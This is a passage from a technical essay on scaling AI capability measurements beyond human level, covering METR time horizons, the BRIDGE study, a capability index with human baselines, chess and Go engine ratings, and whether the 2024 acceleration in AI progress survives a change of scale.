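The survival model also gives no finite difficulty estimate for a problem nobody has solved. If four people each work for 8 hours and none succeeds, the estimated mean solving time is 32 hours divided by zero successes, so it rises without limit, as the Rasch difficulty does for an item with no successes. The failures still give a lower bound, because four such failures would happen less than 5% of the time if the mean were below about 11 hours.

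An expert could instead estimate how long the task would take. This is reasonable when people have done similar tasks, but for a problem that no one can solve, the estimate assumes that somebody would eventually succeed. The age of an open problem can't replace the estimate, because it doesn't show how many hours people have spent on the problem.

A task's length can also be a poor measure of its difficulty. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Conversely, the solution to a problem that nobody has solved may take only an hour to write down.

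The time-horizon scale cannot rank systems above the level of human experts. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system that can do everything human experts can, at the chosen success rate, would have an infinite time horizon. Two such systems would tie even if one also solved hundreds of problems that no person can solve and the other solved none.

### BRIDGE: from AI results to human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, combine METR's times with an ordinary item response scale. They fit a two-parameter model to AI results on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, with 51% of the cells filled. No person is a solver in this matrix. Human results come in only at the second stage, where the researchers fit a straight line between each METR task's estimated difficulty $b$ and the logarithm of its human time $h$:

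$$\ln h = 0.82\,b + \text{constant}$$

On the fitted line, human time grows by a factor of 2.26 with each extra unit of difficulty. Its R-squared is 0.81, so tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI systems, even though the first stage uses no human times.

This figure is high partly because the tasks vary so much in length, from about one second to 30 hours, a ratio of more than 100,000. Errors on single tasks can still be large. If the lengths were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, an R-squared of 0.81 would correspond to a typical error of a factor of about four.

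Liu and colleagues use the line to convert difficulties on the other benchmarks into human times. Those benchmarks must first be on the same scale as METR's tasks, which is possible only through shared solvers. Fourteen models have METR results, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Six of the fourteen also took SWE-bench Verified, and one of those six, GPT-4o, also took Cybench. None of the fourteen took MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, or GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Those two benchmarks connect to human time only through newer models that also took SWE-bench Verified or Cybench.

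Annotators had sorted the SWE-bench Verified tasks into four ranges of human time, which allows a direct check.

| Annotated time | Tasks | Share that BRIDGE puts in the right range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% |
| All | 500 | 41.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that BRIDGE beats the alternatives they tried. A conversion from simple success rates was right for 38.6% of tasks, estimates from Gemini 3 Pro for 36.0%, and estimates from GPT-5.2 for 6.6%. But putting every task in the second range would be right for 52%. BRIDGE's predictions still carry some information about the order, since they agree with the annotations more than chance would predict (a weighted kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

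Some of the mismatch may come from the annotations, which are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on four tasks from the shortest annotated range, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Since BRIDGE uses contractors' times, its predictions should be longer than the annotations. Instead, the predictions cluster between 4 and 15 minutes, while 61% of the tasks are annotated as taking 15 minutes or more.

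The result looks better on Cybench, where the predicted time was within a factor of two of the first human solver's time for 12 of the 13 tasks, although the R-squared was only 0.45. Part of this close match may be luck, because the sample is small and a first solver's time is a different measure from the average time of METR's contractors.

Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved, so the check also covers only tasks that both people and AI systems can solve.

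The study has no human times for MLE-bench or GDPval, so Liu and colleagues could judge only whether the predicted times looked plausible. They split each MLE-bench competition into three items: submitting a valid entry, beating the median competitor and winning a medal. The predicted times rose in that order, with most medal items between 4 and 64 hours. Almost any method would give this order, because winning a medal requires beating the median, which requires a valid entry. On GDPval, a language model judged whether each answer was a success, so errors in its judgments also affect the predicted times.

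BRIDGE estimates that the frontier's time horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. Liu and colleagues call this independent validation, although their line uses METR's tasks and human times. The estimates of the horizon itself agree less closely. BRIDGE gives the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of roughly two hours, while METR's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. BRIDGE has only SWE-bench results for this model, so its estimate depends on the six older models that connect SWE-bench to METR's tasks.

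The line can also give a human time for an item that no human completes. An item 10 units harder than a 16-hour task would get a time about 3,500 times as long, or 56,000 hours, which is 28 years of full-time work. This estimate assumes that a task this hard for AI systems would follow the pattern of METR's tasks, so it is not evidence that a person who worked on the item for 28 years would solve it. That assumption is a bigger problem than sampling error. Ordinary regression with 170 tasks and an R-squared of 0.81 gives the slope a standard error of about 0.03, so at 10 units from the centre of the tasks the error is only a factor of about 1.35.

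### People as test-takers in a capability index

The other design adds people to the table of results as solvers. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, did this with an extended version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gave each human tier, such as "Domain Expert", a row of average benchmark scores alongside the AI models. The lab warned that reaching a tier means only matching those people's accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks.

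A single ability scale could not fit all the data. Most people score close to full marks on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, and many AI models do the reverse. A single ability scale cannot rank people above models on one test and below them on the other, unless the two benchmarks' curves happen to cross between the groups. For its later one-ability index, the lab left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which made the link between people and models tidier by removing the evidence against it.

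In September 2026, the lab published a version with four abilities and all the benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a weight for each ability. The model adds a test-taker's weighted abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers include nine human tiers, from average people to committees of domain experts. The table of scores is only 6% full, and the average test-taker has about six scores.

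With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and weights fit equally well, and repeated runs of the program found two different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. They required higher human tiers to be at least as good as lower ones on every ability, so a domain expert can't be worse than a skilled generalist, or a committee worse than one of its members. They also favoured solutions in which each new AI model was better than its predecessor in the same family. All the runs found the same four abilities only when both assumptions were included.

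The assumed ordering of the human tiers substitutes for missing shared items. Researchers have mostly tested ordinary people on benchmarks that people find easy, and experts on hard ones, so the tiers have few tests in common. The people in a tier also change from test to test, since the experts who took a chemistry test are not the ones who took a software test. The ordering is a reasonable assumption, but it means that the data determine only the size of the gaps between tiers, so the index can't be used as evidence that experts outperform generalists.

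Even with the final model, six of ten runs placed the human tiers in one position and four placed them in another. The table gives the results of the six.

| Ability | Some benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Above every tier |
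| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but untested |

The other four runs put people 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities, so the best models would soon pass every tier. They put people 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence, which leaves the best models below even average people. For comparison, the lab's forecasts generally use only models whose ability has a standard deviation below 0.33. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so the scores give no basis for choosing between them. The six-to-four split can't be read as a 60% probability, because how many runs reach each answer depends partly on their starting points.

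The two groups of runs agree on scientific knowledge, and the probability that the best models are above any given human tier is between 0.85 and 0.95. The researchers caution that this arguably reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, domain experts score 43% and the best model scores 81%. On GPQA Diamond, experts score 81% and the best model scores 95%. The caution is well founded, because every model in the index since 2023 is above all the human tiers on this ability, and those models were not better scientists than committees of experts.

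GPQA Diamond also shows how test-takers who score near chance weaken the link between humans and AI systems. Skilled generalists score 22% on it, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. They would score about the same if the questions were far harder, so their result can't show how far the benchmark's difficulty exceeds their ability.

People's apparent lead over models in legacy question answering is an artefact of missing data. The benchmarks that most clearly define this ability have no results from models newer than mid-2024, and most of the models tested on them already scored around 90%.

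### Linking by time or by scores

| | BRIDGE | Index with human baselines |
|---|---|---|
| What people contribute | Times of successful attempts | Average scores |
| Unit of analysis | Single task | Whole benchmark |
| Number of abilities | One | Four |
| Use of human failures | None | They lower the average score |
| Result for people | A length in hours for each task | A position for each tier on each ability |

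Completion time varies even among tasks that everyone can do. If every professional completes two tasks, one in a minute and the other in an hour, the tasks have identical scores but different times. A link based on time can therefore use easy items that are useless for a link based on scores. Scores are more useful for hard items, because they distinguish a task that one person in ten completes from one that nine in ten complete, even if the successful attempts take equally long.

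BRIDGE's single line also hides differences between kinds of task. According to a note from METR, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks, a gap of about 4.5 to 5.6 units on BRIDGE's difficulty scale. If an analyst used the line from software tasks to convert the difficulty of visual tasks into human time, a task that takes a person 5 minutes could be estimated at 3 to 8 hours. The index can represent such differences by giving people and AI models different ability profiles, but it then needs enough shared tests to link the groups on each ability separately.

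Better data would combine the two designs. The same people would all attempt the same single items as the AI systems, and researchers would record both times and failures. They could then test how well a link extrapolates by fitting it to items that take people less than an hour and using it to predict human times and success rates on longer ones. If the link were not linear within the range people can solve, that would be a reason to distrust extending it to harder problems, but even a link that was linear throughout that range might not stay linear beyond it.

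## What chess and Go ratings show above the best humans

Chess and Go players have used rating scales for decades, and programs now rate above every human on both. Almost all the results at the top come from programs playing each other. These ratings are therefore the best available record of how a scale works above the level where people can supply results.

### How engine ratings are tied to human ratings

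The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess engines (programs that play chess) since 1984. Its members run 20-game matches between engines at tournament speed. A program then uses Elo's formula to calculate each engine's rating from its score and the average rating of its opponents.

Games between engines determine only the differences between their ratings, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. By early 1995, 136 computers had played 41,088 games for the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). The SSDF set the list's overall level using several hundred tournament games between computers and people. That level was tied to Swedish ratings, and American ratings were about 150 points higher.

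SSDF was already finding it harder to arrange meaningful games against people. It considers a match uninformative if the opponents are more than 400 points apart. If we ignore draws, an engine rated 700 points above a person should win about 98% of games, which gives it a 70% chance of winning every game in a 20-game match. At 900 points the chance is 89%, so winning all 20 games would do little to distinguish a 700-point gap from a 900-point gap.

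According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page, the association lowered its ratings by about 180 points in total between 1985 and 1989, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top engines were rated too high compared with humans. Subtracting the same number from every rating corrects the average but leaves the gaps between engines unchanged. If only the top engines were overrated, the correction made the weaker engines' ratings too low.

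Later lists often set their overall level without new human games. SCCT (2021) fixed the engine Shredder 13 at 3275 and calculated the other ratings relative to it. *Chess.com Computer Ratings* (2020) describes a single benchmark tournament in which the engine Ethereal earned a rating of 3578 against engines from another list. Two lists that choose different reference values will differ by a constant, even if they agree on the rating differences between engines.

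Lists can also differ by a stretch. Computer Chess Index (2026) compared its ratings, which come from controlled engine matches, with those on the online chess site Lichess, and found this approximate relation:

$$\text{Lichess rating} \approx \frac{\text{Index rating}}{1.8225} + 987$$

A gap of 400 points on the index corresponds to about 219 points on Lichess. If both lists used the standard Elo curve, the stronger engine would be expected to score 91% with a 400-point gap and 78% with a 219-point gap. Moving either list's zero point can't reconcile these predictions, because it doesn't change the gaps between ratings. The mismatch probably comes from differences in opponents, time limits and the share of draws, all of which affect how often the stronger engine wins.

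SSDF noticed that its rating list became "squeezed" as games accumulated, with the top and bottom engines moving closer together. It suspected a fault in Elo's system. Sampling error could also explain some of the narrowing, because noise spreads out early ratings and more games reduce that noise.

### The AlphaGo series

DeepMind's Go programs reached ratings much further above human play. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published ratings for four versions of AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The last, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself.

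| Program | Rating | Results against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | None reported |

The researchers calculated the ratings by Bayesian logistic regression from a tournament among these programs at five seconds a move. They fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at previously published values. They also included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because the ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

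Those two matches are the only human results Silver and colleagues list among their inputs. A 4–1 result corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, with a standard error of about 190. The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero comes entirely from games between programs.

Master's 60 wins against humans would have added little. If we treat the games as independent and the opponents as equally strong, the wins show with 95% confidence that Master was at least 516 points above its opponents. *Truth From Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human, which implies that Master was more than 1,170 points above the best human. The games against humans could have established less than half of that lead.

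AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 in a separate match with two hours of thinking time each. Their ratings predict a score of 87%, so the result supports the rating gap at the top of the scale. The match also settles an ambiguity about the rating unit. The paper's formula, read literally, uses powers of $e$ and would predict only 69%. The usual powers of ten give the 87% prediction and also fit the paper's statement that a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Confusing the two would stretch or shrink every gap by a factor of 2.3.

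Self-play can inflate ratings when researchers rate each new version of a program only against the one before. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes this problem in Leela Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaGo Zero. In tests against fixed opponents, Leela Zero did improve, but by less than its ratings suggested. *SAI* (2019) adds that inflation is a particular concern with gating, in which a new version replaces the old one only after beating it in a match.

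AlphaGo Zero's training promoted a new version only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. A score of 55% corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. A version that is truly 20 points stronger can pass only with a lucky result, and a rating taken from that match alone would overstate its gain by at least 15 points. These errors are all upward, so they do not cancel over many promotions. Silver and colleagues' tournament did not rely on promotion matches, and the SAI researchers tested each network against a fixed panel of opponents.

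### Draws between strong chess engines

Elo counts a draw as half a win, so an engine that never loses but draws most of its games scores only slightly more than half the points. The largest possible rating gap between two engines therefore shrinks as they draw more of their games.

| Share of games drawn | Highest possible score | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 72% | 64% | 100 points |
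| 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| 98% | 51% | 7 points |

The second row matches the result of a 2017 match between DeepMind's AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish. In 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 points. The decisive games alone, 28 wins and no losses, give no finite estimate of the lead but imply that it is at least 380 points with 95% confidence.

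Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 100-point lead predicts AlphaZero's share of the points in similar games, while the larger one describes how often it wins the games that aren't drawn. Neither measures how much better its moves are. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, improvements near perfection will produce smaller and smaller rating gains.

Draws were also common in the SCCT tournament, at 51% of 5,060 games. These figures show how far draws can limit gaps, but not how much the gaps would grow if the same engines drew less often. Testers could find out by replaying matches from opening positions that favour one side, with each engine playing both sides. Go largely avoids the problem. Silver and colleagues gave White a 7.5-point bonus, and the half-point prevents tied scores.

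### Cycles

A rating list needs a consistent order. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can predict all three results correctly.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues found such a cycle among three Go programs. Two were AlphaGo variants, one using a value network (which estimates who is winning) and the other a policy network (which suggests moves). The third was Zen, an older program.

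| Match | Observed chance of a win for the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches. For the last column, Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two more numbers to represent the cyclic part of its results. This predicts every winner correctly, but some of the improvement is to be expected, because with three numbers for each of the eight programs, the model has up to 24 numbers to fit 28 pairings.

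The three programs had Elo ratings within about 125 points of each other, and the two AlphaGo variants were not the strongest versions. The cycle shows that Elo ratings can misorder programs of similar rating, but it is no reason to doubt that AlphaGo Zero is stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

When players beat each other in a cycle, their ratings depend on who takes part. Suppose rock, paper and scissors are three players, and each beats the one it normally defeats 75% of the time. If each pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating. Adding a second scissors player puts rock about 88 points above paper, even though paper beats rock 75% of the time. An item's difficulty can similarly change with the population used to calibrate it.

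Programmers can create cycles deliberately. Some tune an engine's library of opening moves against particular rivals. SSDF tries to limit the effect by testing new engines against many opponents, including old ones that the new engines' programmers are unlikely to own.

### When the order holds but the gaps do not add

Ratings can also fail when there is no cycle. Suppose A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C. Each result corresponds to a 200-point gap, so Elo puts A 400 points above C and predicts that A will score about 91% against C. This is equivalent to multiplying the odds of 3.17 to 1 by themselves, which gives about 10 to 1.

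If A instead scores 85% against C, that result implies a gap of only 301 points. The order is still A, B, C, but no three ratings can reproduce all three results. A fit to equal numbers of games would put adjacent players 173 points apart and predict scores of 73%, 73% and 88%, none of which match the actual results.

One such result might be chance, since a score near 91% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points after 100 games. If the shortfall persisted and similar trios showed the same pattern, a different response curve might make the rating gaps add up again. But if trios with the same first two scores gave different third scores, no curve could make the gaps add up, because the gap between two players would depend on which third player the analyst used to measure it.

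Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo* that failures of this kind can even reverse the order of two players. In their example, player 1 beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, while player 2 almost always beats player 3. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. If every pair plays the same number of games, player 2 has the highest total score. Elo therefore rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predicts that player 1 will win only 39% of the games between them.

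Their alternative gives each player a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$. When the results have a consistent order, the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v_i v_j(u_i - u_j)}}$$

A more consistent player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones more reliably. Consistency works much like an item's discrimination in the two-parameter model, and it creates the same problem: the gap in strength alone no longer determines the chance of winning.

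Bertrand and colleagues compared Elo with their own method by hiding 20% of the pairings in a range of games and predicting the results. Their method did better on average, with the largest gains in games known for cycles, such as simplified poker. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against ranking players in a single order than against adding rating gaps within such an order. In a simulated game that was half Elo and half cyclic, the typical error was 19 percentage points with Elo and 18 with their method. When the cyclic part rose to three-quarters, the errors were 25 and 11.

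In an analysis of more than 4.7 million Lichess games between strong chess players, the fitted results had a fully consistent order when only pairs who had met more than 80 times were included. Results from StarCraft II, a strategy video game, were less orderly even with more than 200 games per pair. The chess finding supports ranking players, but a consistent order doesn't imply that rating gaps add. The players were also all in the upper part of one site's ratings, so the finding provides little evidence about whether gaps add across the thousand or more points between people and the best programs.

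### Problems as opponents

Chess puzzle sites can rate puzzles with the method Pelanek describes for teaching software, which treats each attempt as a game between player and puzzle. A puzzle that nobody solves always has a rating, but the rating never settles. Suppose a puzzle starts at 1500, K is 40, and every attempt comes from a new player rated 2000 who fails. The first failure raises the puzzle's rating to about 1538, and each later failure raises it by a smaller amount.

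| Failed attempts | Puzzle's rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,844 |
| 100 | 2,499 |
| 1,000 | 2,939 |
| 10,000 | 3,344 |

Eventually, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 400 points to an unsolved puzzle's rating. This equals the 2.3 logits by which a tenfold increase in failures raised the lower bound on an item's difficulty. The rating therefore depends on the puzzle's popularity, and an unsolved puzzle with more attempts would rank above one with fewer, even if the second was much harder.

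Programming contests offer a different method because many contestants with known ratings face the same problem at once. An organiser can rate the problem by finding the rating at which the expected number of solvers equals the actual number. If one of 1,000 contestants rated 2000 solves a problem, the problem's rating is about 3200. If nobody solves it, the organiser has to leave it unrated or use a convention such as counting half a solver, which gives about 3320. The organiser also has to decide whether contestants who never reached the problem count as failures.

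Balduzzi and colleagues put tasks and players in the same table. Chess ratings come from games between players, but an analyst can compare two problems only through the solvers who attempt them. The smallest test of whether rating gaps add therefore needs two solvers and two problems, and the analyst cannot run it if neither solver ever succeeds on one of the problems.

When a program becomes too strong for every rival, its developers can match it against an earlier version or a copy with less time to think. SSDF estimated in the 1990s that doubling an engine's speed added about 70 rating points, so running one engine at several speeds would provide a series of closely matched opponents. Developers can extend the rating scale this way without writing new problems, and the rules determine who won even if no person understands the moves.

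Researchers can build the same kind of ladder for AI systems that attempt mathematics or programming problems by varying how much time and computing power each system may use. This provides more solvers near a problem's level if at least one of them sometimes succeeds. It does not provide easier versions of a problem that they all fail, and it works only where people or programs can check the answers.

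Problems have an advantage over players as reference points because they stay the same, whereas a chess engine's rating can change when its rivals tune their openings against it. The same mathematics problem can therefore link solvers tested years apart, unless its solution becomes public and enters later systems' training data.

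## Whether equal steps mean the same at the top of the scale

Testers can have strong chess programs play each other as often as they like, so they can check directly whether rating gaps are additive. The evidence is less direct for AI systems that attempt problems, but analysts can fit several scales to the same results and see which conclusions change with the scale.

### One record, three histories of progress

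As with the exponential relabelling described earlier, an analyst can apply any increasing function $g$ to every ability and every difficulty, as long as the response curve undoes the change. If $\theta' = g(\theta)$ and $b' = g(b)$, the Rasch curve becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g^{-1}(\theta') - g^{-1}(b'))}}$$

This formula converts the new values back to logits before calculating the chance of success, so every prediction stays the same. Suppose the best AI system gains exactly 1 logit a year.

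| Year | Ability in logits | Ability as odds ($e^\theta$) | Square root of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 2.00 |

Progress that is steady in logits is exponential in odds and slows down in the square root of logits, but all three scales predict the same results. A good fit alone therefore can't show that logits are the correct scale.

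Forecasts also depend on which column an analyst extends, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Suppose two analysts agree about every result through year 2. One extends the logit column in a straight line and expects an ability of 4 in year 4, which gives a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 4. The other extends the last step in the odds column and expects odds of 16.7, or 2.8 logits, which gives a 23% chance on the same item.

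| Statement | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|
| System A is more capable than system B | Yes |
| System A should score 60% on this benchmark | Yes |
| One group of systems took 8 months to get from A's level to B's, and another took 20 | Yes |
| The gap from A to B is larger than the gap from C to D | No |
| Progress sped up gradually over the last three years | No |
| Item 1 is twice as hard as item 2 | No |

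"Twice as hard" could mean halving every solver's odds of success, which under the Rasch model is a difference of 0.69 logits. That claim about odds is true on any scale. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that such claims describe how likely a solver is to answer correctly, and that the skill behind the answers need not rise in proportion. A coding system with 1,000-to-1 odds of beating a rival on some test need not be a thousand times better at coding.

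### Hours, doublings and index points

AI researchers already use scales that differ in this way. METR's time horizons, measured in minutes, have grown exponentially, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen roughly in a straight line. Lewis calls these essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. The percentage of METR's tasks that a system completes has also risen in a nearly straight line, by about 6 percentage points for each doubling of the horizon.

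Measuring progress in doublings instead of minutes can change which of two gains is larger. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 719 minutes. The difference of 426 minutes is larger than the entire gain from zero to Opus 4.5. But the horizon doubled only 1.3 times between the two models, compared with about 13 times between 2019 and Opus 4.5, based on the two-second horizon given for 2019 by Globaia, a website that summarises METR's results.

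Minutes have a true zero and a fixed length, so a horizon of 719 minutes is 2.5 times one of 293, but the longer tasks are not necessarily 2.5 times as difficult. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for that person. This fits studies of how long people take to answer test questions, which usually find times that spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If he is right, each doubling of time is an equal step in difficulty, and the exponential growth comes from how people's times increase with difficulty. But he accepts that the numbers are consistent with either reading.

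### A curve and a straight line

The most direct evidence on the response curve comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared the logistic curve with a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%.

| | Logistic curve | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC (lower is better) | −6,490 | −6,472 |
| Number of parameters | 253 | 253 |

AIC measures fit and penalises extra parameters. The models have the same number of parameters, so the one with the smaller squared error on the same data should also have the lower AIC, but here it doesn't. This is probably because the errors come from cross-validation, in which the model predicts scores left out of the fit, while the AIC values come from a fit to all the scores. If so, the logistic curve fits the known scores slightly better and the line predicts unseen ones slightly better. An AIC difference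 of 18 would usually be clear evidence for the logistic curve, but that interpretation assumes independent errors, and the errors for related systems and benchmarks probably aren't independent.

The two curves differ most in the tails. The next table shows how much capability a gain in score represents on each curve when both are centred at 50% and have the same slope there.

| Gain in score | Logistic curve (logits) | Clipped line (same units) |
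|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The same differences appear at the bottom, so a system that moves from 1% to 2% on a very hard benchmark gains 17 times as much on the logistic curve as on the line. This matters little for systems with many middling scores, since both curves treat those scores alike. Lewis considers the choice of curve relatively minor for the broad trend. He finds a correlation of about 0.97 between index scores and the systems' ranks, so even replacing the scores with ranks gives a similar trend. The choice matters more for small gaps between successive systems and for any system whose results are mostly near 0% or 100%.

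With enough data, researchers can tell which curve fits. Chess federations moved from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. That finding relied on large numbers of games between mismatched players. There are fewer benchmark results near 0% and 100%, and wrong answer keys and lucky guesses affect those results most.

Comparing two curves also leaves an assumption untested, because each fit uses the same curve shape for every benchmark and changes only the position and slope. Without a shared shape, an analyst could bend the curves a little more with each harder benchmark and make steady progress look like acceleration or a slowdown. Lewis doubts that a rise from 22% to 37% represents the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95% on every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles or software repair. The two rises are not quite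 equal on the logistic curve, at about 0.73 and 0.95 logits, but their ratio must be the same on every benchmark.

### The acceleration of 2024

The best-known claim that depends on equal steps is that AI progress sped up in 2024. In the two-line fit by Ho and colleagues, the best systems gained 0.352 units per year before the break in April 2024 and 0.689 per year after it. The ratio is about 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration. Including the sparse results from before 2023 gives a ratio of about 1.7 and a break in mid-2024.

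Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it reported one in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the method caught every real doubling of speed, a detection would raise the odds of a real doubling by a factor of only about 2.6. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. Their simulations also assume a capability scale with equal units, so the 38% includes only false alarms from noise and would miss any caused by an uneven scale.

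Later estimates from Epoch AI also show faster progress. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the index's growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points after, but warns about estimates for systems from before 2023. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. It fits eight growth curves, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, to four measures of capability. For each measure, the analysts fit the curves to early data, predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index built from single mathematics questions. Separate lines for reasoning models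 and other models described all three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, built from WeirdML's machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

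Claims of a more recent acceleration use similar measures. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The accompanying benchmark trend uses Anthropic's own version of the index. METR also said the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

### Whether the break survives a change of scale

If the acceleration was sudden, its size survives any smooth change of scale. When an analyst replaces capability $C$ with $g(C)$, the rate of progress becomes

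$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(C) = g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

Capability is the same just before and just after the break, so a smooth change of scale multiplies the rates of progress just before and after it by the same number, and their ratio stays at about 1.95. To remove a sharp break, the new scale would need a kink at exactly the level the best systems had reached in April 2024. But a scale that smoothly compresses its upper part can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line.

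The data do not clearly show which kind of acceleration occurred. Smooth curves predict about as well as broken lines in Epoch AI's tests, and the date of the break varies with the analysis. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits METR's horizons and dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024, more than half a year before Epoch AI's date for the same measure. That start is also earlier than OpenAI's release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024.

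Lewis gives a reason why the scale might have a kink at about the right level. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Suppose systems steadily gain 1 logit a year in general skills and 2 in reasoning. If reasoning tests rise from a quarter of the benchmarks to three-quarters, the average measured gain rises from 1.25 to 1.75 logits a year, even though progress has not sped up in either skill.

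When Lewis refitted the index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large values. This matches his explanation, but the same pattern would appear if newer benchmarks separate systems more sharply and the fit accounts for this correctly. Lewis considers the case far from conclusive.

METR's task suite also joins two kinds of tasks. The easiest quarter are single actions that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer software tasks. The share of tasks that systems complete starts rising faster at about 25%, where they move from the first group to the second. Long tasks should separate systems more sharply, because they need many actions to succeed in a row. A system that succeeds on 95% of single actions would complete a chain of 20 about 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% would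 do so 82% of the time. If Lewis is right, the break in METR's data does not independently confirm the break in the index.

None of these studies reports a test that would settle this. Ho and colleagues compare the overall fit of the logistic curve and the clipped line but do not report an estimate of the break under the clipped line. Epoch AI's 2026 study varies the shape of growth over time but keeps the response curve fixed. An analyst could refit the break with several response curves, or use only benchmarks published before the systems they score. Comparing how long reasoning and non-reasoning models took to cross the same stretch of capability would be a stronger test, because the result would be the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of capability scores.

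### Four growth curves for METR's data

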